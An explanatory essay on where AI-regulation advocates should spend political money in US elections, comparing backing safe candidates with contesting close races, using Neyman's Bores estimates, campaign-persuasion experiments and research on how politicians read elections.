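# Safe candidates or close races: where AI safety advocates should spend in elections

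## The choice, and what counts as a safe candidate or a close race

Since 2025, groups that want stricter rules for advanced artificial intelligence have become large spenders in United States elections. Their money is limited, and they can spend it in two broad ways. They can support candidates who will probably win anyway, hoping other politicians will conclude that AI rules are popular and safe to support. Or they can spend on races with uncertain outcomes to try to get a particular person elected. People who debate this choice do not always mean the same thing by a "safe" candidate.

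### Elections and the money in them

Every two years, voters elect all 435 members of the House of Representatives, each from a single district, and about a third of the 100 senators, who represent whole states. In the general election in November, a Democrat usually faces a Republican. Each party's voters choose its nominee in a primary some months earlier. Many districts are safe seats, which lean so heavily towards one party that its nominee is nearly certain to win in November. The only real contest in a safe seat, if there is one, is the dominant party's primary. In California and Washington, all candidates share one primary ballot and the top two advance, so two Democrats can face each other in November.

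Money reaches these contests by separate legal routes. One is hard money, which goes directly to a candidate's campaign to spend as it needs. For 2025–26, the legal limit is $3,500 per person per election, or $7,000 for a donor who gives for both the primary and the general (Inside Political Law, 2025). Raising a large sum of hard money therefore takes many donors. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that a thousand people giving the maximum would supply $7 million, about as much as any cause can raise this way.

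A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It instead funds independent expenditures, mostly advertisements for or against a candidate. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces the arrangement to two court rulings. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend independently on elections. In *SpeechNow*, an appeals court then removed the limits on contributions to groups that only spend independently. The judges reasoned that spending without coordination carries no risk of corruption. The strategy of backing likely winners depends on politicians closely following this kind of spending.

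Two networks of super PACs are fighting over AI regulation. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with $100 million in backing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light national rules and preemption, a federal law that would override the states' own AI laws. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Public First followed a few months later, led by two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It wants stricter rules, and its funders include the AI company Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, and employees of AI companies. It supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function" for his own network (Los Angeles Times,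 *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*).

Super PACs must report their donors. A 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit advocacy group, need not, and it may give to super PACs. The super PAC's filing then names the non-profit but not the non-profit's donors. Public First has such a non-profit, Public First Action. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, at least $5.5 million passed through it to super PACs from donors it does not name. Anthropic was its only disclosed donor and had barred the use of its $20 million to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million had to come from somebody else. Leading the Future names all its donors, but it also funds a non-profit of its own that does not.

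### Safe seats and safe candidates

A safe candidate is someone who will very probably win both the primary and the general election without the spender's help. Such candidates often run in safe seats, which are districts that one party is very likely to win. Molly White's *Election results*, for example, lists New Jersey's 5th District as solidly Democratic. Super PACs there spent $512,385 supporting the incumbent, Josh Gottheimer, and nothing on his Republican opponent, Sean Kirrane. By November, Gottheimer was a favourite in a safe seat, and Kirrane's race was hopeless. Two other situations fall between these two extremes.

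| Situation | Who will win | What added money can change |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite in a safe seat | The favourite, at both stages | Almost nothing about the result; perhaps how the winner and other politicians behave |
| Close primary in a safe seat | Unclear until the primary, then nearly certain | Which member of the dominant party holds the seat |
| Close general election | Unclear until November | Which party holds the seat |
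| Hopeless race | The opponent | Almost nothing about the result |

Much of the disagreement over strategy comes from failing to distinguish a favourite in a safe seat from a close primary in a safe seat. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found shortly before the November election that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. But the two networks had also put $50.7 million into primaries, most of it where the outcome was in doubt, so the 5 percent figure doesn't show a policy of backing sure winners. Of that $50.7 million, $21.3 million was spent on one candidate, Alex Bores, a state legislator behind New York's AI safety law, who lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. The seat was safe for the Democrats, but the nomination was in doubt. Counting that money as safe-seat spending would group the AI networks' most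 expensive fight of the year with advertising for a safe candidate like Gottheimer.

Confusing safe seats with safe candidates misleads people on both sides. Anyone who dismisses all safe-seat spending as waste also dismisses contested primaries, where a group can choose between two candidates of the same party who may differ a lot on AI. People who favor safe seats because "the money goes further there" may be using evidence from contested primaries to justify giving to candidates with no serious opponent. Holding office doesn't make a candidate safe either. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat whom Public First supported, narrowly won her 2026 primary.

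A race is close if its outcome is uncertain before the vote, which is different from having a narrow margin afterward. White counts a general election as competitive if forecasters rate it "Toss-up" or "Lean", and treats "Likely" and "Solid" races as having a favourite and an underdog. Primaries rarely get such ratings, so spenders rely on polls and judgement. Tom Smith, who volunteered for the Bores campaign, estimates that about 2 percent of open-seat primaries come down to 100 votes or fewer. Far more are uncertain in advance, because polls are noisy and a race that looked even in the final week can easily end in a comfortable win.

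### The Overton window

Some advocates hope to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians believe they can support without losing office. Joseph Overton, an executive at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. According to the Mackinac Center (2025), he wanted to explain to potential donors how think tanks affect policy even though they take no part in elections. He arranged the possible policies on an issue from the least government intervention to the most and pointed out that politicians can work only within a limited part of that range. His colleagues named the window after him when he died in 2003.

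People now use the term for almost any attempt to make an idea respectable, including through elections. But the Mackinac Center says that although politicians can sometimes shift the window by endorsing a policy outside it, "this is rare". It regards them as "more followers than they are leaders" and credits most of the movement to families, churches, media, think tanks and slow changes in social norms. Joseph Lehman, the Center's president, wrote in The Daily Wire that lawmakers follow "by ratifying what the people have chosen". If that is right, helping a few congressmen is a poor way for a super PAC to start moving the window.

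This argument has a gap, because the window depends on what politicians believe voters will tolerate, and politicians can be wrong about voters or afraid of something else. In the Los Angeles Times story, 58 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they worried government would not go far enough in regulating AI. The same story quotes Doug Calidas, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saying that members of both parties were "scared" of a repeat of the crypto industry's 2024 campaign against its critics. On that reading, voters had already accepted AI rules, and the prospect of hostile advertising kept politicians away. Money from supporters of AI rules could then make a difference without changing voters' minds. Carson promised in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that "no elected official will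 stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Supporting politicians in this way is a more modest goal than moving the window in Overton's sense, and probably a more realistic one.

### Two ways for spending to pay off

Both approaches fit into one sum:

**value of spending = (change in the chance of winning × how much better this winner is than the alternative) + (change in the behaviour of everyone who watches)**

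The case for spending in close races rests on the first term. Suppose a group defines a champion as a legislator who treats AI safety as a leading priority and has a record of work on it. It scores the champion at 10 and the likely alternative at 2. If $1 million raises the champion's chance of winning from 45 to 50 percent, the first term is 0.05 × 8, or 0.4. If the same sum went to an equally good candidate who already had a 97 percent chance, it might add half a percentage point, for a value of 0.04. The numbers are invented, but the tenfold gap gives an idea of how large an advantage the safe candidate would need on the second term to be the better buy. The gap in quality between the candidates matters as much as the odds. If both candidates in a close race would vote the same way on AI, the first term is zero, however close the race.

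The case for safe candidates depends on the second term. "Everyone who watches" includes the candidate who gets the help and may later take the group's calls, colleagues deciding whether to sponsor a bill, and people thinking of running next time. Ordinary interest groups have long spent with this term in mind. Alexander says they usually give to the incumbent when the incumbent will obviously win, and to both sides when the race is tight. Since the two gifts roughly cancel out, giving to both sides makes sense as a way to get a hearing from whoever wins, not to change the result. It is less obvious why a politician with no real opponent should care about the help. Hard money is useful to such a politician, who can pass it on to colleagues or the party and earn goodwill that later helps win leadership posts. The consultants Alexander spoke to had no good explanation, beyond habit and nerves,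 for why such a politician would care about super PAC advertising.

Others have drawn much the same distinction. Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, an essay on AI safety money in politics, gives political spending two goals, "get them to care, and get them elected". He would meet the first everywhere before spending on the second, because he doubts that money achieves much in fiercely contested races. Daniel Eth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, explains that advertisements by AI super PACs talk about whatever voters already care about. They are meant to give politicians a reason to take the spender's side, not to persuade voters about AI.

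The second term can also be negative. Leicht thinks that heavy spending by the industry has already led some candidates to avoid AI altogether. The two terms also affect each other, because people watch close races more than foregone ones. A champion who wins a close race sends a stronger message than an incumbent who wins easily, but losing one may frighten colleagues off. So a group cannot assign each cheque to one term and add up the results.

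### Expected wins

Groups on both sides advertise their win rates, which mean little without a baseline. The right baseline is the slate's expected number of wins, which is the sum of its candidates' chances of winning before the group spent anything.

Suppose a group backs three candidates who, without its help, have 95, 90 and 50 percent chances of winning. The expected number of wins is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.50 = 2.35. If the two favourites win and the third candidate loses, the group can announce that it won two races out of three, but that is slightly worse than the result it would expect from spending nothing. If all three win, the group is 0.65 wins ahead, but this is weak evidence that its spending helped, because all three would win about 43 percent of the time without it (treating the races as independent). If the chances were instead 50, 40 and 30 percent, the expected number of wins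 would be 1.2, so two wins out of three would be a good result, even though the group would announce the same record.

The record of Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, shows how much a win rate can depend on the mix of races. Its spokesman claimed a success rate of roughly 92 percent in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The AI networks' totals should be separated in the same way. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled, against 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future spread its money more widely and backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher rate doesn't show that its money did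 more.

The estimate has to come from before the spending, which is difficult because forecasters' final ratings already reflect months of advertising. If a super PAC lifts a candidate from an even chance to a strong favourite, those ratings will make it look as if the candidate never needed the help. Comparing actual wins with expected wins also tests only the first term of the sum, the effect on who wins. If a slate of incumbents wins exactly as often as predicted, the spending changed no results, but it may still have changed what those incumbents and their colleagues are willing to do. Finding that out takes evidence from Congress.

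## How much a dollar can change the result of a close race

Donors can try to estimate the first term of the sum, the change in a candidate's chance of winning, before they give. Eric Neyman, who works at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, did this for Alex Bores on October 20, 2025, the day Bores announced his run for Congress. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), Neyman calculated that raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point would cost about $85,000 in donations that day, or about $105,000 later in the year. Neyman was asking readers to donate, and planned to give the legal maximum of $7,000 himself, but he showed every step of his calculation, so readers can replace any number they doubt.

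### Neyman's estimate

A thousand extra votes change the result only if the candidate would otherwise lose by fewer than a thousand. Neyman therefore needed to know how likely a loss that narrow was and how much a thousand votes would cost. New York's 12th District is safe for the Democrats, so he considered only the primary.

He gave Bores a 20 percent chance of winning, against 50 to 60 percent for Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman with close ties to the retiring congressman. He guessed that Lasher would get 35 percent of the vote, Bores 25, the city council member Erik Bottcher 15, and everybody else 25. He started with a crude model in which the winner's margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30 points, so the chance of a margin under one point is 1 in 30. Multiplying by two thirds, the chance that Bores is one of the top two, and by one half, the chance that Bores then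 loses, gives a 1 in 90 chance, or 1.1 percent, that Bores loses by less than a point.

Neyman then used a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about shares that must add up to 100 percent. Each candidate gets a parameter, and a candidate's average share is that parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. Neyman chose 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which add up to 10 and give averages that match his guesses. The sum also determines how widely results vary around those averages. With a sum of 10, Bores's share has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so he could easily get 15 percent or 35 percent. In this model, Bores lost by less than one point about 1.45 percent of the time. Neyman expected 90,000 voters, so 1,000 votes would be about 1.1 points, and he estimated a 1.6 percent chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. Reasonable changes to the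 parameters made little difference.

He was much less sure what a vote costs. His rule of thumb is that $100 of advertising wins one more vote in a primary that gets little media attention. He admitted that he had no good source for it, only his own sense of what primaries cost and figures he had heard from experts. He tripled it for Bores, because campaigns in a rich district raise a lot, which makes each further dollar less useful, and because New York television is expensive. The rest is arithmetic:

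- 1,000 votes at $300 each cost $300,000.
- $300,000 buys 1.6 percentage points, so one point costs about $190,000.
- Early money is worth 2.5 times as much on launch day and twice as much in the rest of 2025, which lowers the price to about $75,000 or $95,000.
- Hostile spending makes donations about 10 percent less effective, which raises it again to about $85,000 or $105,000.

Early fundraising helps candidates win endorsements, because politicians and unions don't like to waste endorsements on candidates who can't win, and they judge who can win partly by early fundraising. A large first total can also keep rivals out of the race. These effects make early money worth more than late money, and advertising has little to do with it. Political operatives told Neyman that early money was worth two to four times as much. He chose an estimate near the bottom of that range because operatives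 have a reason to make every appeal sound urgent.

Last, he estimated how Leading the Future would respond if Bores raised an extra $1 million on his first day. He thought the network was 80 percent likely to get involved anyway, and would then spend perhaps $300,000 more. He added a 5 percent chance that the extra million would draw it into a race it would otherwise have skipped, where it would spend about $2 million. He counted a super PAC dollar as worth a quarter of a dollar donated early, so the expected extra spending cancelled about 8.5 percent of the benefit, which he rounded up to 10.

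Neyman also estimated how much a Bores victory would matter. He thought that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounts for a tenth of those decisions, and that Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI. He doubled the product to allow for higher offices Bores might later hold. The resulting reduction in the chance of catastrophe is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Past elections offer some check on the vote model, but nothing comparable exists for these factors. The estimate also compares Congress with and without Bores, so it would be smaller if Lasher also turned out to support AI rules.

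### How firm the estimate is

A month later, in *Epistemic Spot Check*, Michael Dickens (2025) rebuilt the model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities. He thought the model's structure was very reasonable, but his main objection was that Neyman had used single numbers where he should have used ranges. Using ranges, Dickens was 50 percent confident that a point cost between $36,000 and $380,000, roughly an elevenfold spread. Neyman's own 50 percent range for launch day was $40,000 to $170,000, roughly a fourfold spread.

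Nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from the cost per vote. Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for research on it and found one estimate of $145, from congressional elections in the 1990s, and a mail experiment that implied an implausibly low cost. He kept Neyman's $300 but used a plausible range that spanned a factor of ten. He called two other inputs, the multiplier for early money and the discount for hostile spending, "completely made up". He suspected that the discount, 10 percent, was too small but kept it, partly because he wrongly believed that super PACs could not advertise for or against particular candidates.

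Neyman revised his estimates in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), two months before the primary. He put Bores's chance of winning at 30 percent. He now expected a $3,500 donation to win about five votes, down from his original estimate of twelve. The cost per vote had risen from about $300 to $700 because Bores had raised more than Neyman expected and outside groups were spending far more. A close finish had also become more likely, which made each vote more valuable, and Neyman estimated that $3,500 would still raise Bores's chance of winning by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points. Raising it by one percentage point therefore cost a little under $350,000, about four times the cost on launch day.

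Smith, the Bores volunteer, later estimated that a percentage point was 250 votes and that $3,500 bought about four votes, or about $220,000 a point. The two men worked on the same campaign and used similar methods, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Bores lost to Lasher in June (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), but one loss can't show whether a 20 or 30 percent estimate was sound.

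### Toss-ups and favourites

The same method works for other races. A commenter on Neyman's post guessed that one extra vote costs $2,500 in television advertising in a toss-up between a Democrat and a Republican, because most voters will back their party whatever they see. Suppose that 300,000 people vote in such a race and that the final margin has a standard deviation of 6 points around an expected tie. A million dollars of advertising then adds 400 votes, or 0.13 points of margin, and raises the chance of winning by about 0.9 percentage points. Now suppose the candidate is 20 points ahead and everything else stays the same.

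| Race | Cost of one added vote | Votes from $1 million | Gain in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores's primary, with Neyman's inputs and no bonus for early money | $300 | 3,300 | about 5 percentage points |
| General-election toss-up | $2,500 | 400 | about 0.9 points |
| General election, candidate 20 points ahead | $2,500 | 400 | about 0.003 points |

The votes cost the same in the last two rows, but the favourite gains about 260 times less because those votes almost never decide the race. With these assumptions, a candidate 20 points ahead has a 0.04 percent chance of losing, so no amount of money could raise their chance of winning by even a tenth of a point. The ratio depends heavily on how uncertain the margin is. If the margin's standard deviation is 8 points rather than 6, the favourite gains about 0.03 points, still less than a twentieth of what the toss-up candidate gains.

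The political scientist James Snyder derived a general rule for dividing money among races in *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources* (1989). Two parties with fixed budgets spend across many districts, each taking account of what the other will do. In a simple version of the model, a candidate's chance of winning, *p*, is her side's share of all spending in the district, adjusted for any starting advantage. If her side spends *x*, one more dollar raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*)/*x*. A party that wants as many seats as possible should therefore spend in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an even race, 0.16 at 80 percent, 0.05 at 95 percent and 0.01 at 99 percent.

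A party that wants a majority should instead give more to districts likely to decide who controls the chamber. If the party is ahead nationally, those districts lean its way, because it can lose its majority only by losing some of them.

An AI safety group has less reason than a party to care which district decides the majority. It wants particular people in Congress, so it should multiply *p*(1 − *p*) by how much better its candidate is than the likely alternative. A candidate with a 95 percent chance deserves the same money as one in an even race only if the gap in quality is about five times as large. The *x* in the formula also matters, because a dollar does less where others have already spent heavily, so an obscure primary with two serious candidates could be a better buy than a famous one with the same odds. The simple rule leaves out differences in opposition. Snyder's parties face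 each other in every district, but an AI network may be the only outside spender in one race and meet a rival network in the next.

### What experiments show about advertising and canvassing

These sums depend on the price of a vote, and political scientists have studied persuasion far more carefully than campaigns have. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 49 field experiments, 40 from existing studies and nine that they ran with a door-to-door canvassing organisation. In a typical experiment, a real campaign mails, phones or visits a random group of voters and leaves a similar group alone, and researchers compare how the two groups vote.

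In general elections, contact in the last two months moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.29 to 0.55. The best guess is that campaigns persuaded one voter for every 800 they contacted. Contact earlier in the year changed minds when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect wore off before election day. Kalla and Broockman attribute this to party labels. Close to a general election, most voters know which party they prefer, and little a campaign tells them will override that preference.

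Primary voters cannot choose by party label, because all the candidates belong to the same party. The average effect in primaries was 4.51 points, but this average comes from only seven estimates, and its interval runs from −1.40 to 10.42. The largest effects, of 18 points and more, all come from one study of telephone calls and canvassing. The two most precise estimates are much smaller, at 0.4 points for automated calls and 1.4 points for mail. If a mailing costs between one and three dollars per voter, an effect of 1.4 points means that a vote costs roughly $70 to $210, or more if many recipients did not vote. Neyman's guess of $100 for an ordinary primary therefore seems reasonable.

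The canvassing experiments give a cleaner comparison, because the same organisation worked in both kinds of election. Before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, its conversations raised support for its candidate by about 11 points when measured a week later. In the 2016 general election, they had no measurable effect on the final vote, on average. The exception was in some states where the organisation ran early experiments to find out which voters would respond, then concentrated on those voters. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting would have.

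Only two of the 29 estimates from the last weeks of general elections concern television, and Kalla and Broockman say that the evidence there is thinner. To add evidence, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied more than 4,500 general-election contests between 2000 and 2018. They counted how many more advertisements the Democrat ran than the Republican in each county during the last two months. Campaigns may advertise where they already expect to do well, which would make a plain comparison misleading, so they compared neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. Voters on either side of such a border are much alike, but may see very different amounts of advertising.

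In this comparison, a lead of 100 ad airings raised a candidate's share of the vote by 0.018 percentage points in presidential elections, 0.038 in Senate elections and 0.084 in House elections. The effect was even larger for minor state offices. Sides and colleagues attribute the pattern to voters knowing less about candidates for lower offices. In surveys, 15 percent of people could not say how liberal or conservative the presidential candidates were, and 47 percent could not say this about House candidates. They estimate that a vote costs about $365 for president, $200 for the Senate and $125 for governor. They also found little sign of diminishing returns except at very high levels of advertising.

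These results are consistent with Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero, because even a very large lead in House advertising moves the vote by less than one point, and an experiment on a few thousand voters would usually miss an effect that small. Television can still matter because it reaches so many people. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed 49 advertisements to 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign, in 59 randomised experiments, repeated weekly. The average effects were small, whoever paid for the advertisement and whichever party the viewer supported. Coppock said in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale news release, that effects of this size "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election". Online advertising looks no stronger. Coppock, Green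 and Porter (2022) randomly assigned precincts to receive advertisements that totalled 1.1 million views, and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote.

The price of a general-election vote is therefore still very uncertain. At $200 a vote, the Senate figure from Sides and colleagues, spending $1 million on the toss-up in the table would raise the chance of winning by about 11 points instead of 0.9, making it a better buy than Bores's primary. But $200 is probably too low for a House race, because many House districts share a television market with their neighbours, so much of the audience can't vote in the race. The estimate also measures the effect of a lead in advertising, which an opponent can remove by matching the spending. Whether contested primaries are better value than contested general elections depends on the price of a vote, which nobody has measured well for House races.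 The comparison with safe candidates doesn't depend on it, because even at $200 a vote, the candidate who is 20 points ahead gains less than 0.05 points.

No study of comparable quality covers television advertising in primaries, which Sides and colleagues left out of their data. Their explanation suggests that the effects should be larger there, since primary voters often know little about the candidates and have no party label to guide them. But this is an extrapolation, and voters in a primary with $20 million of advertising have already heard a lot about the candidates.

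### Evidence from the campaign trail

Smith's figures are mainly useful as a check on Neyman's. Smith estimates that 2 percent of open-seat primaries are decided by 100 votes or fewer, while Neyman's crude model gives about 0.4 percent for a primary with 90,000 voters. This suggests that Neyman did not overestimate the chance of a narrow loss, though part of the difference is that many primaries have far fewer voters than Manhattan's.

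Smith also estimated that a good canvasser gains a third of a vote per hour and a weaker one a tenth. If 250 votes raise Bores's chances by one percentage point, that would take 750 hours of good canvassing. Canvassers put their success at closer to one vote an hour, and Smith used his judgement to lower that figure. Nobody compared the people he spoke to with similar people whom canvassers had missed. The Philadelphia experiment provides some evidence for his estimate. If a conversation adds 11 percentage points of support, a canvasser who has three real conversations an hour gains about a third of a vote. Neyman was less hopeful and guessed that a volunteer would need five to ten hours to gain each vote.

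Smith bases his estimate for advertising on Iowa's 2026 Democratic Senate primary. Zach Wahls led the polls by about 15 points before a super PAC spent about $10 million supporting his opponent, Josh Turek. Turek then took a 20-point lead in the polls and won by about 25. Smith credits the super PAC with shifting the margin by about 75,000 votes, or roughly $130 a vote. He prefers a figure of $200, to allow for other causes of the shift.

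That allowance may be much too small. A before-and-after comparison also captures the effects of everything else that happened during those weeks, such as Turek's own campaign, news coverage, endorsements and undecided voters making up their minds. Early primary polls often measure little more than which name voters recognise. The super PAC may also have picked Turek because its own research showed that he was rising, and if so, some of the change would have come anyway. And Smith chose the example because the swing was so large, whereas races in which $10 million made no visible difference don't get retold. The Iowa race is still good evidence that a 15-point lead in an early primary poll doesn't make a candidate safe. But it provides only a weak estimate of the cost per vote, and the true figure is more likely to be above $130 than below it.

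### Hard money against super PAC money

Neyman mostly discusses donations made directly to a campaign, and he counted a super PAC dollar as worth about a quarter of a dollar given early to the campaign. Much of that gap comes from timing. By his figures, at least half of an early donation's value comes from showing endorsers that the campaign is strong, and that benefit disappears near election day. If early money is worth 2 to 2.5 times as much as late money, a late dollar to the campaign is worth only about 1.6 to 2 times as much as a super PAC dollar.

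Several things explain the remaining advantage. Federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a television station's lowest advertising rate in the weeks before an election. A campaign can also pay for staff, events and travel. Smith said the campaign's best volunteer lost an hour and a half a day because the campaign was saving money on a parking space. Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who has worked for campaigns and super PACs, pointed out in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* that a clumsy advertisement by an outside group can hurt the candidate it was meant to help. He said candidates want a fully funded campaign first and super PAC support second.

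Legal limits complicate the case for hard money. Half of a $7,000 donation is for the general election, and a candidate who loses the primary has to return that half. Neyman still recommended giving the full amount in 2025, because all of it appears in fundraising reports and makes the campaign look stronger. After the last report before the primary, he advised new donors to give only $3,500.

One advantage of a large super PAC is that it can test many advertisements and run only those that work. Hewitt et al. (2024) found that experts struggle to predict which advertisements will persuade people and that experiments help, but that the gains go mainly to campaigns with enough money to show the best advertisements widely.

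The totals are also very unequal. Transformer reported that Anthropic employees had given about $880,000 directly to candidates by the end of March 2026, and compared this with $25 million of spending by AI super PACs. A reader commented on the article that hard money would have to be about 20 times more efficient to have equal influence. The figures imply 28 times, and nothing in Neyman's estimate comes near that. But this ratio concerns total influence, and a donor deciding where to send the next dollar needs to know how much that dollar would help. Bores received $186,000 of the employees' money. If all of it had arrived in 2025, it would have raised his chances by about two percentage points at Neyman's original prices. For a donor still under the legal limit, a direct donation early in a close primary is probably the best use of the money. A group with $10 million for one candidate could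 give little of it directly, so most of it has to go through a super PAC.

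## How a win or a loss might change what other politicians do

Money barely changes a favourite's chance of winning, so the case for backing safe candidates depends on how politicians behave afterwards. Supporters of this approach have several possible effects in mind. A record of wins may give AI rules a reputation for being popular. Members who would have won anyway may feel grateful and take the advocacy group's calls. Others may change their positions to avoid the group's opposition. Members who already favour AI rules may speak up once they know somebody will defend them. These effects work on different people, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

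### Reputation

Smith argues that most people judge a campaign only by whether it won. Before the New York primary, he expected that if Bores lost by 2,000 votes or more, the people he had urged to donate would feel short-changed and stop listening to him about elections. If Bores won, they would decide Smith had been right. Yet a donation makes no more difference in a comfortable win than in a comfortable loss. Smith thinks professionals make the same mistake. Canvassing experts avoid new methods for fear that their candidate will lose, and different groups of Democrats hold contradictory beliefs about what works.

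If Smith is right, a group can build a reputation for little money by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. He thinks Leading the Future and Fairshake already build theirs by opposing several underdogs. When the underdogs lose, observers conclude that opposing either super PAC ruins a campaign. But Smith's evidence comes mostly from donors and volunteers around one campaign. Members of Congress have more reason to look closely at why somebody won, and their staff can tell them which seats were safe.

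*Comparing Competing Theories on the Causes of Mandate Perceptions* (Grossback, Peterson and Stimson, 2005) examines how members of Congress interpret national elections, covering every Congress elected from 1960 to 1998. It classifies votes as liberal or conservative, calculates each member's usual share of liberal votes, and counts the members who started the session well away from their usual position, in the direction of the party that had just won.

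More members shifted when the winning party had gained many seats or the presidency had changed hands. A gain about 45 seats larger added roughly 36 members, and a change of party in the White House added about 40. A president's large margin of victory did not increase the number and, if anything, reduced it. Grossback and colleagues attribute this to surprise. Everyone expected Richard Nixon to win easily in 1972, so members learned nothing new about voters from his landslide. Only 72 of them shifted that year, compared with 257 in 1980, when Ronald Reagan defeated a sitting president.

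This evidence covers only 20 elections, and it concerns swings between parties, not a single issue. The measure is also rough. By this measure, only 78 members shifted after the 1964 election, which the same researchers treat as a clear mandate, compared with an average of 130 across all 20 elections. But the point about surprise is sound whatever the exact counts, and it means safe wins are unlikely to impress politicians.

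Suppose, with invented numbers, that a congressman thinks it equally likely that supporting AI rules hurts a candidate or does no harm. A favourite who supports them would win 95 percent of the time if that support hurts her and 97 percent if it doesn't. When she wins, his belief that support does no harm should rise from 50 percent to only 50.5. In a close race, where a supporter's chances might be 45 and 55 percent, a win should raise it to 55 percent. It would take about ten safe wins to move him as far as one close win. If the favourite lost, his belief should fall to about 38 percent, so each safe candidate offers a slight rise in his belief and a small risk of a much larger fall.

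Politicians may not reason this carefully, however. Peterson, Grossback and colleagues (2003), in *Congressional Response to Mandate Elections*, doubt that elections really carry the messages people read into them. But politicians have to act within months, before anyone has carefully analyzed the results, and many act as if the message were real. A false impression that AI rules win elections could therefore still change votes in Congress. That impression would be hard to create with safe seats, because the elections that changed how members voted were ones that people in Washington found striking, and few people find it striking when an incumbent holds a safe seat.

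AI super PACs mostly advertise about other issues, so when voters re-elect a congresswoman after seeing these advertisements, they have learned nothing about AI, and her win does not show what they think of it. At most, other politicians learn that her position on AI did not stop her from winning.

Politicians do misjudge voters, so an election result might correct some of their beliefs. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) compared what state politicians believed about opinion in their districts with survey estimates of it. The study collected 3,765 surveys in 2012 and 2014, covering nine issues. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, by more than 20 percentage points on issues such as gun control. Even in districts where most people supported same-sex marriage, Republican politicians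 believed on average that opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians were hearing from an unrepresentative group, because Republican voters contacted their representatives more often in those years.

According to Good Authority, a follow-up survey for an early version of the research found that politicians appeared to learn nothing from campaigns or elections that would correct these errors. By contrast, Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll, changed how legislators voted. None of this research covered AI. But if a group wants to convince members that AI rules are popular, polling their districts is probably a better use of money than running health care ads for a candidate who can't lose.

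The people around politicians may also misjudge public opinion. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* reports research by Alexander Furnas and Tim LaPira showing that government officials, lobbyists and media figures all tend to overestimate how much the public agrees with them. An official who dislikes AI rules will probably assume that voters dislike them too, and a win in a safe seat gives that official little reason to reconsider.

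### Access and gratitude

Members in safe seats still decide whom to meet and whose arguments to hear. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get better meetings. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation, asked 191 House offices to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives all belonged to one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns, but only a third of the offices, chosen at random, received an email describing the attendees as donors. The other offices received the same email with the word "constituents" instead.

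| Most senior person offered | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Calling the visitors donors mainly raised the rank of the person they met. The differences for senior officials are very unlikely to be due to chance, although they are based on few meetings. When the visitors were called donors, 8 of 64 offices offered the member or the chief of staff, compared with 3 of 127 when they were called constituents. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The experiment provides little evidence about policy, because only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups.

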